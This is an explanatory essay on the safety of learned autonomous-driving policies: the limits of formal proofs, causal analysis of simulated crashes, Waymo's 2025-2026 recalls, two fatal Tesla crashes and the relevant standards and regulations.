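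For driving, deciding what to prove is the harder part. The rule "The truck stops whenever a car is within 20 metres" is easy to write down, but it is wrong if the truck is already in the junction. A proof about single decisions also doesn't cover a whole journey unless it includes a model of how other drivers respond. The proof is then only as good as that model. A truck with a verified network can still crash if a camera misses a car or if the network's inputs can't represent a police officer. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that engineers can't fully guarantee the behaviour of such systems before deployment.

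Some proofs concern training instead of the finished network. The ADV-0 study proves a lower limit on a policy's return in real traffic:

return in real traffic ≥ return under attack − (γ√2/(1 − γ)) × V × √D

V is the highest possible value, and D measures how far the generated traffic departs from the ordinary traffic model. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the factor in front of V is 140. Once D exceeds about 0.00005, the subtracted term is larger than any return the policy could earn, so the guarantee is useless in practice. The guarantee also assumes that real traffic stays close to the model.

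### Tracing a crash to its causes

After a crash in simulation, engineers want to know which parts of the scene caused it. Elimelech and colleagues look for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the crash when they remove all the others. They treat the neural network as a black box and only rerun the simulation, so the method doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

They demonstrated it on 32 crashes of a simulated car that steers past 6 to 15 obstacles using lidar. The search had to consider only obstacles that the car had detected before it crashed, and to count a rerun as the same failure only if the car hit the same obstacle. Otherwise, removing one obstacle could lead to a different crash further on, which the program would wrongly treat as the original one.

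Trying every combination took a median of 64 simulations with 6 obstacles and 1,152 with 15. A second version removes obstacles at random to estimate each one's *responsibility*, then tries the most responsible ones first. An obstacle's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set that includes it and changes the outcome when removed. With 200 random trials, this version needed a median of 399 simulations for 15 obstacles and still found a smallest set every time. With 6 obstacles, it was slower than trying every combination. The typical crash depended on two or three obstacles.

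Knowing what reproduces a crash does not show how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, but removing 1 and 3 together does. Heat maps made by changing one input at a time would miss both obstacles. A companion study, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), also takes into account how far an obstacle would have to move to avoid the crash, since learning that a shift of a few centimetres is enough is more informative than learning that removing the obstacle is.

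From the answers, an engineer can learn that two parked vans and a cyclist together caused a crash, which is a good start for new test cases, but not why the network handles that arrangement badly. Getting the answers also requires a simulation that reproduces the crash. For a crash on a real road, somebody first has to reconstruct the scene and have access to the software, which outsiders rarely have.

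### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have already failed on the road in ways that the company's own tests did not prevent. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that crews had to pull an empty Waymo car out of high water in San Antonio in early April 2026. On April 20, another empty car drove onto a flooded road there, and the water swept it into a creek. The road had a speed limit of 40 miles per hour, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

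According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". In at least some cases, then, the car could detect the water and still fail to stop. This suggests a fault in the car's decision-making rather than its sensors, but the report's description does not identify the component responsible. NHTSA records that Waymo first tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. These changes kept the cars away from the hazard while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

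The second recall began with cars that drove into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo's safety committee reviewed six cases in late April, in which cars had passed ramp closure signs, and seven more in May, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. The recall affected 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognize the construction zone, or both. Wrong priorities would be a planning error and a missed construction zone a perception error, but the description does not specify how often each occurred.

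Waymo began installing new software on June 16 to recognize construction zones and avoid entering them, according to the recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 10, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and at the end of November it still had no permanent remedy.

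On the same day, Waymo issued another recall because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, a fault it had already corrected with an update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall, in December 2025, of cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing.

None of these descriptions identifies a reinforcement learning policy as the cause, and reinforcement learning is only one part of Waymo's system. A badly learned value could make the system give one hazard too much weight against another, but so could a badly chosen setting in a hand-written rule, and the two would look the same from outside.

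### Two Teslas that stopped on the freeway

Even less is known about two crashes that each killed a driver in October 2025. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) relays reporting by Electrek, which matched the crashes to Tesla's filings with NHTSA. On October 6, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, where one lorry knocked it into another. On October 31, a 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, shortly after 3 a.m., and a pickup truck hit it from behind.

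The filings confirm that a driver-assistance system was on and that the cars were stationary. Tesla withheld from the public, as confidential business information, the account of each crash, the software version and the field for the system's operating area. The system may have reacted to an obstacle that did not exist or stopped because the driver no longer responded, or the driver may have braked. Each would call for a different remedy. Without the redacted parts, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell whether a learned policy caused the car to stop, let alone whether model uncertainty contributed.

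### Safer on average

The same fleet that drove into floods and construction zones has a good safety record overall. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites company data from 170 million driverless miles in which Waymo was 13 times better than human drivers at avoiding crashes involving pedestrians, which would mean about 92% fewer such crashes.

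Both figures come from the company and depend on the human drivers it chose for comparison, who should drive on similar roads at similar times. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had two, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from 82% to more than 99%. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Even a fleet with no deaths in 170 million miles could have a true rate of up to 1.8 per 100 million miles, above the American average of about 1.2.

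A good average is compatible with new kinds of failure because ordinary situations dominate it. Suppose human drivers and a driverless fleet cover the same distance, with these numbers of injury crashes:

| Situation | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99 | 15 |
| Floods and closed lanes | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

The fleet has 80% fewer crashes but is five times as dangerous in floods and around closed lanes. Its cars don't get tired or look at phones, which prevents many common crashes, but they may misjudge a scene that almost any human driver would understand.

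Injury statistics don't show a dangerous failure until someone is hurt. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, although the cars put construction workers at risk. At half a million trips a week, the rate Waymo gave in May, that was about one incident per 260,000 trips. An inspector who took 1,000 rides would have had a 99.6% chance of seeing none.

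A fault in shared software also affects the whole fleet at once, unlike one driver's bad habit. Fox Business reports that regulators estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the flooding defect. But if an update works, it can repair them all.

### What standards and rules require

Safety standards allow for some hazards remaining unknown. The older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A learned policy that follows its weights exactly and drives into a flood has not malfunctioned in that sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case as *safety of the intended functionality*. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows of them. The developer must make known hazards acceptably safe, look for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The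 standard does not set a universal number of test kilometres.

Other standards cover parts of that argument. ISO 34502 groups test scenarios by whether the disturbance involves the car's perception, the surrounding traffic or the car's own motion. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence, which the developer must keep checking against experience on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to AI components in vehicles and calls for checking whether the training data cover the conditions in which the car will drive. None of these standards requires proof that the network is safe, and a developer can meet them with a policy that nobody can interpret.

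The United States has no federal approval test for a driving policy. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet existing safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights, and NHTSA acts when it finds a defect. In a recall, the manufacturer has to describe the defect and the remedy. If the remedy isn't ready, as in the recall over flooded lanes, the manufacturer has to amend its report later. States can add their own conditions, and California used its permit system to take Waymo off the freeways.

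The European Union requires approval before cars go on the road. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reports from vehicles in service. Driver-assistance systems fall under UN Regulation 171, which leaves the human driver responsible. The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under that regulation in April 2026. According to Popa, the Dutch regulator has kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, so outside researchers can't examine the evidence it accepted for the learned parts of the system.
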